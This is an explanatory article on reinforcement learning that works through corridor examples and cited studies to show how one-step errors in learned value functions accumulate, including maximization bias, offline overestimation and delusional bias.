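# How errors accumulate in learned value functions, and what that means for risk

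## What is a value estimate, and why is it built from other estimates?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. A *value function* predicts how much reward lies ahead from a given situation. Programs use these predictions to compare actions whose consequences arrive much later. Engineers can also replace the reward with a measure of harm, such as collisions or money lost, and the function then predicts how much harm lies ahead. Most current methods learn the function by training each prediction to agree with the program's own prediction for the next moment, so an error in a later prediction can pass into an earlier one.

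### A corridor of ten cells

A robot moves along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, with a charging dock in cell 10. The *state* is the cell the robot occupies. The robot has two *actions*, forward and back, and going back in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Each action earns a *reward* of −1 and the task ends at the dock, so the robot does best by reaching the dock in as few actions as possible. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. "Always go forward" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss in every cell.

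The *return* is the total reward from a given step to the end of the task. For a robot that goes straight from cell 1 to the dock it is −9. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here G_t is the return from step t, and r_{t+1} is the reward for the move made at that step. With γ = 0.9, the return from cell 1 is about −6.1 instead of −9. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ).

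The same figure, 1/(1−γ), roughly measures the *horizon*, the number of steps over which value must travel back. The horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.995. If the task ends sooner, its own length is the horizon. The choice of γ matters a lot in long tasks. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used 0.995 for a simulated humanoid in a maze, where an episode can last 4,000 steps. At the start of the episode, a reward on step 4,000 counts for about two billionths of its full value. The paper used 0.9999 for robot-arm tasks of up to 5,000 steps, where a reward on step 5,000 keeps about 61% of its value.

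The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return when the robot starts in s and follows π. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return when the robot takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. Under the forward policy without discounting, cell 5 has a value of −5. Going back from cell 5 has a value of −7, because the robot takes one move to reach cell 4 and then six to reach the dock. A *critic* is a table or neural network that estimates these values.

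### The Bellman equations

A return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step onward. Averaging over everything that might happen in that next step gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Here, s′ is the next state, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. The outer sum averages over the actions the policy might choose, and the inner sum averages over the states each action might lead to. For cell 8 of the corridor under the forward policy, the equation reduces to −2 = −1 + (−1).

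For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices. An asterisk marks the values of that policy:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\,\big]$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

In the last line, a′ ranges over the actions available in the next state. A robot that had Q* would need no further planning, because the best action in each cell is the one with the largest Q*.

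The fixed-policy equation defines one value by another, but only the true value function satisfies it at every state and action. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) restates this result and another standard one, that if you put any guess into the right-hand side for all states and actions at once, the largest error in the result is at most γ times the largest error in the guess. Applying the equation this way is called a *backup*, and it carries value from a later state to an earlier one. With γ below 1, repeated backups converge to the true values. An exact backup requires every transition probability and every reward, but a learning program usually has only sampled transitions and rewards.

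### Waiting for the outcome, or trusting the next estimate

Monte Carlo learning waits until the task has ended, adds up the rewards, and moves the estimate some way toward the observed return:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, replaces the return with one observed reward plus the current estimate for the next state:

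$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Training an estimate on a target that contains another estimate is *bootstrapping*. Suppose that α = 0.5 and γ = 1, that every estimate starts at zero, and that the robot starts in cell 8 and drives forward to the dock, twice. The first three TD updates are these:

| Move | Target | Change in the estimate |
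|---|---|---|
| First run, 8 to 9 | −1 + 0 = −1 | V(8) goes from 0 to −0.5 |
| First run, 9 to 10 | −1 + 0 = −1 | V(9) goes from 0 to −0.5 |
| Second run, 8 to 9 | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | V(8) goes from −0.5 to −1 |

The true value of cell 8 is −2. In the last update, the target is half a point too high only because V(9) is still half a point too high. Monte Carlo learning on the same two runs uses the correct target of −2 both times and brings V(8) to −1.5.

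Waiting for the outcome therefore works better in a corridor without chance. But suppose the floor is slippery, and each forward move has a one-in-five chance of leaving the robot where it was, still with a reward of −1. Each cell then takes 1.25 moves on average, and the true value of cell 1 is −11.25. A Monte Carlo return from cell 1 includes the random variation from nine cells and has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the later estimates are right, the one-step target includes the variation from only one move and has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, the standard deviation of the Monte Carlo return rises to nearly 18, while that of the one-step target stays at 0.5.

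*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the full return as unbiased, meaning right on average, but noisy. It describes the one-step target as having little noise but carrying the bias of the current estimate, which shrinks as the estimates improve. Sutton found that TD learning converged faster and with less data than Monte Carlo learning on a five-state random walk. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that TD learning converges to the correct values under suitable conditions if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state. One compromise between TD and Monte Carlo learning is the n-step return, which sums several observed rewards before using an estimate.

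*Q-learning* applies the same idea to the Bellman equation for the best policy:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

If the robot backs from cell 5 into cell 4, the target is −1 plus γ times the better of the two estimates in cell 4. The target does not depend on the action the robot takes next, so a robot that wanders at random can learn the values of going straight to the dock, provided that it keeps trying every action. If its policy settles on certain actions too early, it may leave others untried and their values unknown, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns about for Monte Carlo methods.

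### Why anyone accepts the bias

Value estimates are built from other estimates partly because this lets a program learn sooner. A Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode, but a TD target is available after every step, so the program can learn from incomplete sequences (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). For a machine that runs without a natural end, the complete undiscounted return is never available.

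Bootstrapping also lets a program reuse old data. In *off-policy* learning, a program estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. Xu and colleagues say this makes logged experience usable in robotics and industrial control. Learning is *offline* when the program has a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated offline datasets of up to a billion transitions for simulated robots, using scripts that moved objects or wandered through mazes without aiming for any particular test goal.

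Full returns are hard to use when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Suppose a logged robot started from cell 5 and turned back three times on its way to the dock. Its return of −11 reflects that erratic policy, whereas the forward policy would have earned −5. Each move in the log is still good evidence, because the result of a move from a given cell doesn't depend on which policy chose it. A one-step target therefore takes the reward and the next cell from the log and uses the current estimate of that cell's value for the rest of the return.

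TD learning also combines experience from different runs. Suppose twenty logged runs on the slippery floor pass through cell 6, and only one of them began in cell 5. That run reached cell 6 in one move and then, by bad luck, took nine more to reach the dock, while the other nineteen averaged five moves from cell 6. Monte Carlo learning has only one return for cell 5, so it estimates the cell's value as −10. TD learning, repeated over the log until the estimates settle, uses all twenty runs to value cell 6 at −5.2 and therefore values cell 5 at −6.2, close to the true value of −6.25. In the same way, TD learning can join runs that cover only the first half of a corridor to runs that cover only the second half, which researchers call stitching.

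It is less clear how much of this benefit remains outside small tables. Two runs in a corridor meet in the same cell, but two runs of a robot with many joints and sensors almost never pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and sets them down. In training, the agent moved boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid; in the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a neural-network version of Q-learning did almost perfectly, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse in the test than in training. With four boxes, Q-learning failed every test.

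In another task, the agent trained on moving two boxes while a third already stood on its target, and the test required it to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods also succeeded here, probably because a neural network assigns similar values to similar states. Enlarging the critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance more than the choice between Monte Carlo and TD learning did. The tasks used simple grids, and the agents collected 500 million new transitions as they learned, so the result is only weak evidence about learning from a fixed log. It weakens the claim that only bootstrapping can combine experience, but not the arguments for bootstrapping based on speed and the use of old data.

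Bootstrapping with a neural network is difficult in practice because the network being trained also supplies its own targets, so every adjustment moves the targets too. The usual remedy is a *target network*, a separate copy of the critic that supplies the estimate inside the target. In fitted Q-evaluation, a method that Fujimoto and colleagues study, the program holds the copy fixed while it trains the critic, then replaces the copy with the current critic after a set number of steps. In their maze and block-moving experiments, Xu and colleagues instead moved the copy half a percent of the way toward the critic at every step. Both approaches make the targets steadier, but the targets still contain estimates, which are now slightly out of date.

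### Residual and value error

There are two ways to ask how wrong a critic is. The *one-step residual*, also called the Bellman error, is the gap between an estimate and its own one-step target. The *value error* is the gap between the estimate and the true expected return:

$$e(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over chance and over the policy's next action a′. A positive value error means that the estimate is too high. Many textbooks use the TD error, the quantity in brackets in the TD update, which has the opposite sign to the residual because it subtracts the estimate from the target. Apart from sign, the TD error matches the residual only on average or when nothing is random, because it comes from a single observed move.

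State values have the same two errors. After the three updates in the table, V(8) is −1 and V(9) is −0.5. The one-step target for cell 8 is −1.5, so the residual there is 0.5. The true value is −2, so the value error is 1.

A program can estimate the residual from its data, and training usually tries to make it small. Anyone who relies on the critic needs to know the value error, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to measure, since finding the true values requires full knowledge of the environment. Researchers therefore build tasks whose true values they can calculate exactly. Park and colleagues use a "combination lock", a harsher version of the corridor. It has H states in a row, and the correct action moves the agent one state forward, while the wrong one sends it back to the start. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, each step gives a reward of −1,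 so the correct action after i states of progress is worth exactly −(H − i), and the wrong action is worth −(H + 1) everywhere. An experimenter can then compare the critic's estimate at every state with both its training target and the true value.

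## How do small one-step errors add up to a large error in value?

After the three updates in the corridor, cell 9 had an estimate of −0.5 and a target of −1, so its residual was 0.5. The residual in cell 8 was also 0.5, and the two add up to the value error of 1 in cell 8. Xu and colleagues derive this as a general identity for deterministic chains, and it holds for any critic at any point in training.

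### The sum of later residuals

Suppose a fixed policy passes through a series of states with no randomness, and the value at the end, step H, is known. Q_t is the critic's estimate at step t, e_t is the residual there and ε_t is the value error. Leaving out discounting for now, the residual is

$$e_t = Q_t - r_{t+1} - Q_{t+1}$$

The true values satisfy the same equation with a residual of zero. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward and leaves

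$$e_t = \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon_t = e_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Each value error is therefore the local residual plus the value error one step later. Applying this repeatedly until the end, where the error is zero, gives

$$\varepsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{H-1}$$

With discounting, each later residual counts for a little less:

$$\varepsilon_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-t-1} \gamma^k\, e_{t+k}$$

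A state's residual can therefore be zero even when its value estimate is badly wrong. In a 1,000-step chain without discounting, if the last step has a residual of 5 and every other residual is zero, all 1,000 estimates are wrong by 5.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a version that allows for chance in both the environment and the policy:

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,e(s_k,a_k)\;\big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\big]$$

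Here s_k and a_k are the state and action k steps after the policy starts from s and a, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible paths. The residuals in this sum are signed, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Residuals at state-action pairs the policy never visits have no effect.

### Square-root growth and linear growth

The size of the sum depends on the signs of the residuals. Xu and colleagues model the residuals as random noise that varies between training runs, with a mean of zero, a standard deviation of σ and only weak correlation between steps. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so n residuals have a total variance of nσ² and the typical value error is σ√n. Over 1,000 steps with residuals of about 0.01, the typical error is 0.32. If every residual is +0.01, nothing cancels and the error is 10.

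Discounting limits both kinds of growth, because residuals far beyond the horizon hardly count. For the same 1,000 steps, the error at the start is:

| Discount factor | Uncorrelated residuals, typical size 0.01 | Every residual +0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.21 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

The errors in the right-hand column are smaller at lower discount factors partly because the values themselves are smaller. A constant residual of 0.01 has the same effect as overstating every reward by 0.01. If the true reward is 1 at every step, the value is off by 1% in all three rows.

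The identity is exact, but the square-root law depends on the noise model, and Xu and colleagues say that it is not a worst case. If neighboring residuals tend to have opposite signs, the error can grow more slowly than the square root. Positive correlation between residuals makes the error larger. A neural network assigns similar values to similar states, so it may make similar mistakes for many steps in a row. Suppose the residuals of 0.01 keep the same sign for 50 steps at a time and each block's sign is random. The 1,000 steps then behave like 20 independent errors of 0.5, and the typical undiscounted total is 2.2, compared with 0.32 when all the residuals are independent.

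Over enough steps, even a slight bias in the residuals adds more error than random noise does. Suppose the residuals are independent, with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. After 100 steps, the bias and the noise each contribute about 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the bias contributes 1 and the noise about 0.32. The bias raises the mean squared residual by only 1%, from 0.0001 to 0.000101, which is too small to notice on a training curve. Xu and colleagues mention one way a critic can become biased, which is by shrinking its estimates toward zero in a task where every reward is negative.

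If a task becomes four times as long, keeping the error at the start unchanged requires reducing the mean squared residual to a quarter under the square-root law, or to a sixteenth if the residuals share a sign. A fully converged table has zero residuals, so it has no such error to accumulate. In practice, limited networks, unfinished training and out-of-date target networks all leave some residual.

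### The worst case for a fixed policy

Some guarantees need no assumption about noise. They use the largest absolute error over all states and actions, which mathematicians call the *supremum norm* or max norm. Let C be the largest residual and E the largest value error. The value error anywhere is the local residual plus γ times an average of later value errors, so

$$E \le C + \gamma E, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

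If γ = 0.99 and no residual exceeds 0.01, the critic's value estimates are off by at most 1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so an error bound of 1 is useful.

The residual alone can't give a tighter upper bound on the largest value error, E. Fujimoto and colleagues show this by adding C/(1−γ) to every true value, which produces a critic whose residual is exactly C everywhere. They also prove that E is at least C/(1+γ). E equals this lower bound when two states lead to each other and have equal and opposite value errors. If the largest residual, C, is 1 and γ is 0.99, E can therefore be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

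### When the estimates also choose the actions

The guarantee becomes much weaker when a program uses its estimates to choose actions. In *approximate value iteration*, the program starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the backup for the best policy, which takes a maximum over actions. Each round adds a new fitting error of at most η in any state (usually written ε in the literature). After the last round, the program acts *greedily*, taking the action in each state that is best according to its estimates.

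An exact backup multiplies the largest distance from the optimal values by at most γ, and the fitting error then adds at most η. If D_k is this largest distance after round k, then D_{k+1} ≤ γD_k + η. Over many rounds, the resulting bound on the distance approaches η/(1−γ).

The second step concerns the policy and goes back to work by Singh and Yee in 1994. Suppose the estimates are wrong by at most δ, and let L be the most that the greedy policy loses, compared with the best policy, from any starting state. The greedy policy may overrate a poor action by γδ and underrate the best one by γδ, so one bad choice costs up to 2γδ. It may then choose badly again from the next state onward, which costs up to γL more:

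$$L \le 2\gamma\delta + \gamma L, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad L \le \frac{2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Putting in δ = η/(1−γ) gives the classical bound:

$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the bound is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require a fitting error below about 0.00005 in every state and every round. Longer horizons make the bound even looser. With γ = 0.999 and the same η, it is 19,980, although the largest possible return is 1,000.

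Scherrer and Lesner (2012) showed in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that the error can actually grow by such a large factor, which researchers had commonly suspected was an artifact of the proof. They used an example from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, where it had already settled the question for a related algorithm, policy iteration. The example has infinitely many states, numbered from 1. In state 1 nothing more happens. In every other state the agent can move down one state without a penalty or stay and receive one, so the best policy always moves and every optimal value is zero.

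The fitting errors in this example are small, but they add to the errors that earlier backups have carried along the row. In round k, the fit makes the estimate for state k too low by η and the estimate for state k+1 too high by η. With the same γ and η as before, the estimate for state k eventually ends up almost 1 too low and the estimate for state k+1 almost 1 too high, while the penalty for staying in state k+1 approaches 1.98. Moving down then appears to be worth 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, and staying appears to be worth −1.98 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.99. A greedy policy may break this tie by staying each time, which loses nearly 198 in total. The loss can be this large because the penalties are larger than 1.

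One factor of 1/(1−γ) therefore comes from errors building up in the estimates, and the other from a policy that repeats the same mistake forever. Scherrer and Lesner found a way to remove most of the second factor without improving the estimates. Each round of value iteration produces a greedy policy, and the agent cycles through the last m of these instead of using only the newest. It takes its first action from the newest policy, its second from the one before, and so on. A policy that changes with time like this is called *non-stationary*. In the example, the newest policy wrongly stays in state k+1, but the one before it moves down from there, so the agent incurs the penalty only once.

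This works because each backup used a different greedy policy, and Scherrer and Lesner prove that the final estimate closely matches the value of running those policies in reverse order, not the value of the last policy alone. If the agent cycles through all of them, the bound falls to 2γη/(1−γ) after many rounds, which is 1.98 instead of 198. If it keeps only the last 100 policies, the bound is about 3.1. This takes more memory, since the number of stored policies has to grow in proportion to the horizon.

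Lesner and Scherrer (2013) then proved that the improved bound is also tight, in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*. In their example, instead of leaving the agent in place, the bad action moves it up the row by just enough steps that it is back in the same state when the cycle of policies restarts.

All these bounds limit the error in the worst state, whereas training a network reduces the average error over the data. An average error of 0.01 over a million states could include an error of 10,000 in one of them. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2013) describes bounds that use the average error instead. They keep the factor 1/(1−γ)² and add a *concentrability coefficient*, which measures how heavily the agent might visit states that have little weight in training. This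 coefficient can be infinite, for example in some deterministic environments.

Errors may accumulate less in algorithms that penalize each new policy for moving far from the previous one. In the analysis that *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) builds on, the policy's loss depends on the average of the fitting errors over all rounds, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. The paper notes that they cancel only under specific conditions, and that errors early in training are often large.

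### Why a low training loss is not a certificate

Anyone watching a critic train sees a loss, usually the mean squared TD error. When outcomes are random, this is not even the squared residual. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the relation for a single state and action whose reward is fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{TD error}^2\big] = e(s,a)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[V(s')\big]$$

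The variance term depends on the critic's own estimates, so a program can lower the loss by making neighboring values too similar. In the slippery corridor, the true values fall by 1.25 per cell, which gives a residual of zero and a mean squared TD error of 0.25. If a critic ignored slipping, its values would fall by only 1 per cell. Its estimate for cell 1 would be wrong by 2.25, yet its mean squared TD error would be only 0.20. Researchers call this the *double-sampling problem* because an unbiased estimate of the squared residual requires two independent samples of the next state. A frozen target network avoids the false minimum because the network in training can no longer change the variance term, but the term still inflates the reported loss.

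Even without randomness, the residual isn't a good guide to the value error, because it is a difference between neighboring value errors, and errors in the same direction largely cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues compare two critics with γ = 0.99 that are both off by 1 everywhere. The critic that is always too high has a residual of 0.01, while the one that is randomly too high or too low has an average absolute residual of 1. They also prove that one can always construct a pair in which the critic with the smaller residual has the larger value error at every state and action.

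Missing data causes a more serious failure. Suppose a log from the original ten-cell corridor contains forward moves from each of cells 1 to 8 but none from cell 9. A critic that adds 50 to the true value of each of the first nine cells has a residual of zero on every logged move. By the identity, the whole error of 50 comes from the residual at cell 9, which the log doesn't cover. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a critic with zero residual on the data but wrong values exists whenever the policy can get from the data to a state and action outside it. More training on the same log cannot rule out such a critic, because its residuals there are already zero.

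They then tested whether these failures occur in practice, using five simulated robots whose movements involve no chance. They compared fitted Q-evaluation and Monte Carlo learning with *Bellman residual minimization*, which adjusts the estimates on both sides of the equation to make the residual small. In one experiment, each method trained on a single run of the policy under evaluation, up to 1,000 steps long, so that no relevant move was missing. The table gives the average absolute residual, followed by the average absolute value error:

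| Robot | Residual minimization | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 / 23.39 | 0.76 / 8.89 | 2.76 / 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 / 5.54 | 0.12 / 1.13 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16 / 8.87 | 0.16 / 1.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 / 16.02 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 / 4.50 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.06 |

For HalfCheetah and Hopper, ranking the methods by residual gives the exact reverse of ranking them by value error. But for Ant and Humanoid, Monte Carlo learning had both the lowest residual and the lowest value error. Residual minimization always had the largest value error, and for Hopper that error was 77 times the residual, not far from the theoretical limit of 100.

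The gap widened when the data came from a noisier policy than the one being evaluated. On the noisiest Humanoid dataset, residual minimization had a mean squared residual of 0.07, but its value error was 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared residual of 484 but a value error of only 10%, and it had the lower value error on all 25 off-policy datasets. Its training loss was no more reliable a guide to value error than the residual, so its advantage comes from how it trains rather than from a better measure of accuracy.

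The residual can still track value error in some cases. Fujimoto and colleagues found correlations between 0.74 and 0.99 for critics trained by minimizing the residual, when measured on data from the policy under evaluation. On slightly noisy data, the correlations for the same method were negative on all five robots.

In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers gave up on the residual too early. They wanted to pick the best of many trained critics from logged data alone, and their residual used the Bellman equation for the best policy. They trained a separate network to predict each critic's average target, which removes most of the noise from the squared TD error, and then compared the critic with the prediction on held-out runs. This method chose good policies on several tasks, including Atari games. Their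 theory requires an accurate estimate of the residual, a small residual in the chosen critic, and data that include every state-action pair with probability at least ψ. If the residual is known exactly, the root-mean-square value error is at most the root-mean-square residual divided by (1−γ)√ψ. With 10,000 equally common state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10,000 times the residual. A residual of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the value error is at most 100, which is the full range of returns when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

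## Why do the errors so often lean in the same direction?

Errors accumulate fastest when they share a sign, and in Q-learning they tend to be positive. The target uses the largest of several estimates, and an estimate is often the largest because it is too high.

### The largest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that a state offers four equally good actions, each with a true value of zero, and that each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and +1, with every amount equally likely. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of them is not. Four random points divide an interval into five equal parts on average, so the highest point lies four-fifths of the way from −1 to +1, at 0.6. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general formula for n equally good actions and noise between −ε and ε:

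$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] - \max_a Q^*(s,a) = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Researchers call this *maximization bias*. A backup multiplies it by γ and passes it to the previous state, where another maximum adds more. If every state has four equally good actions and fresh noise, the bias b settles where

$$b = \gamma\,(b + 0.6), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{0.6\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

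With γ = 0.99, b is about 59, which is more than half the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The bias is largest when all the actions are equally good. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2, the noise can never change which estimate is largest, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected robot navigation to come close to the worst case, since many small movements lead to places that are about equally good, and expected less bias in board games, where few moves are good.

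Bias does harm when it differs between states, because adding the same amount to every estimate would not change any decision. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks with a single reward of 1 at a goal, where values should fall with distance from the goal. The bias grows with distance, because more backups lie in between. If it grows faster than the true value falls, states far from the goal look better than states beside it. With five actions and noise of ±0.1, they predicted this failure for any γ above 0.9375. A lower γ makes neighboring values far from the goal almost identical, so a little noise can reverse their order. They calculated that for a path of 60 steps, no γ works unless the noise stays below about ±0.0094.

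They then trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal, using several kinds of function approximator. Even the most successful kind failed completely at γ = 0.98. In one of the less successful versions, estimates often exceeded their correct values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. The analysis assumes independent, uniformly distributed errors and a deterministic task. The failures appeared even though the experiment violated several of the paper's assumptions, but it covered only one small task.

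Maximization bias can occur even without a neural network. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) applied Q-learning with a table to roulette. The player could walk away with $0 or place one of 170 bets of $1, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with γ = 0.95, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet to be between $22.63 and $22.67. A step size that shrank more slowly lowered the estimates to about $9.60, which was still far too high.

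The upward bias doesn't require random errors either. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if m actions are equally good and their errors sum to exactly zero, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)), where C is the mean squared error. Unless all the errors are zero, at least one must be positive, and taking the maximum selects the largest. With four actions and C = 1/3, which matches the noise in the example above, the bias is at least 1/3.

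"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" tested DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates values from the screen of an Atari game. In all 49 games, DQN's estimates were higher than the discounted returns its policies earned. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the estimates began to rise sharply. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

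### Actions that are absent from the data

A program that keeps collecting experience can correct some of its overestimates. It tries the actions it has overrated, and the worse-than-expected results lower its estimates. An offline program can't make these corrections because it learns from a fixed set of data.

Suppose a log from the ten-cell corridor contains only forward moves, and a neural network estimates the value of going back from cell 6 as +3. The true value is −6, and no return in this task can be positive, but the log has no backward moves to correct the estimate. Without discounting, the Q-learning target for going forward from cell 5 becomes −1 + 3 = 2 instead of −5. Every earlier cell inherits an error of at least 7. The network may underestimate actions missing from the log as often as it overestimates them, but taking the maximum favors the overestimates.

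Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, apply the recursion for approximate value iteration to each state and action separately. With D_k as the distance from the optimal value after round k and η_k as the new fitting error,

$$D_k(s,a) \le \eta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Training reduces the fitting error only for actions in the data, but the training target uses the highest estimated value among all actions. A large error at an action missing from the data can therefore spread to actions that the data cover well.

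Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training soft actor-critic, a widely used deep learning method, on logs of an expert policy for the simulated HalfCheetah robot. The learned policy earned negative returns, but its value estimates were large and positive. A larger log from the same expert did not fix the problem, although more data would reduce ordinary overfitting.

They also found that standard methods often learned well from the logs of a completely random policy but failed on those of a near-optimal one. The random policy tries every action, whereas a good policy rarely makes the mistakes whose values the critic needs to learn. How well the logged policy performed is therefore a poor guide to whether its log is safe to learn from.

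### Choices that no single policy can make

Maximization bias comes from errors in the estimates being compared, but error can also come from the limited set of policies that a critic can represent. A Q-learning backup picks the best next action separately in each state, even if no single setting of the critic's weights would pick all of those actions. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier call the resulting error *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018).

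Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action 2 moves one state forward, and in state 4 it earns a reward of 2 and ends the task. Action 1 ends the task with no reward, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to state 4 instead of ending the task. Always taking action 2 would earn 2, but the critic cannot represent that policy. Its values for action 2 depend on a single weight w, and are 0.8w in states 1 and 2 and −w in states 3 and 4. Its value for action 1 is fixed at zero in states 2 and 3, so preferring action 2 requires a positive w in state 2 and a negative w in state 3. The best policy the critic can represent takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

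Q-learning doesn't find this policy, and its errors depend on the order of the data. If it trains on a batch from state 4, then on batches from states 3, 2 and 1, its estimate for action 2 in state 1 is 2, although no policy that the critic can represent earns anything by taking that action there. If it instead learns while acting and chooses a random action half the time, conflicting updates pull w to about −0.235. The estimate for action 2 in state 4 is then 0.235 instead of 2, so the greedy policy no longer takes that action and earns only 0.3.

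Delusional bias can thus push estimates up or down. More data doesn't remove it, and even a larger network can't represent some combinations of choices if its size is fixed. Lu and colleagues propose a backup that stores several candidate values for each state and action, along with the choices each candidate depends on. It discards a candidate when no setting of the weights could make all of those choices. They prove that the method finds the best available policy when the values are in a table and only the set of policies is restricted, and they offer heuristics for larger problems.

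### Estimates that raise their own targets

A neural network can also inflate an estimate by generalizing between neighboring states. Many game-playing critics summarize the screen with shared layers, then use a separate output for each action. Consecutive screens look alike, so raising an action's value on one screen also raises its value on the next.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this becomes a loop after a move with a positive reward r. Training on the move raises Q(s, a), and generalization raises Q(s′, a) with it. This makes action a more likely to have the largest estimate in s′. If it does, the target becomes r + γQ(s′, a), which is higher than before, so the next update raises Q(s, a) again. If the program keeps replaying the move and the two estimates rise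 together, they approach r/(1−γ), as if the reward arrived at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 could push both estimates toward 100.

The evidence for this loop is limited so far. In the game Alien, which has 18 actions, Chen and colleagues counted how often the best next action in the target matched the action just taken. If the two were unrelated, there would be about 2 matches in a training batch of 32 moves, and the counts were consistently higher. But repeating an action is often the right choice in a game, so a match doesn't prove that the estimate raised its own target.

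In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues barred the target from reusing an action that had just earned a reward. This clearly improved scores in Alien but made little difference in Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout, where the unrestricted version sometimes did slightly better. They suggest that the loop does more harm when rewards are frequent but may help a program learn from rare rewards.

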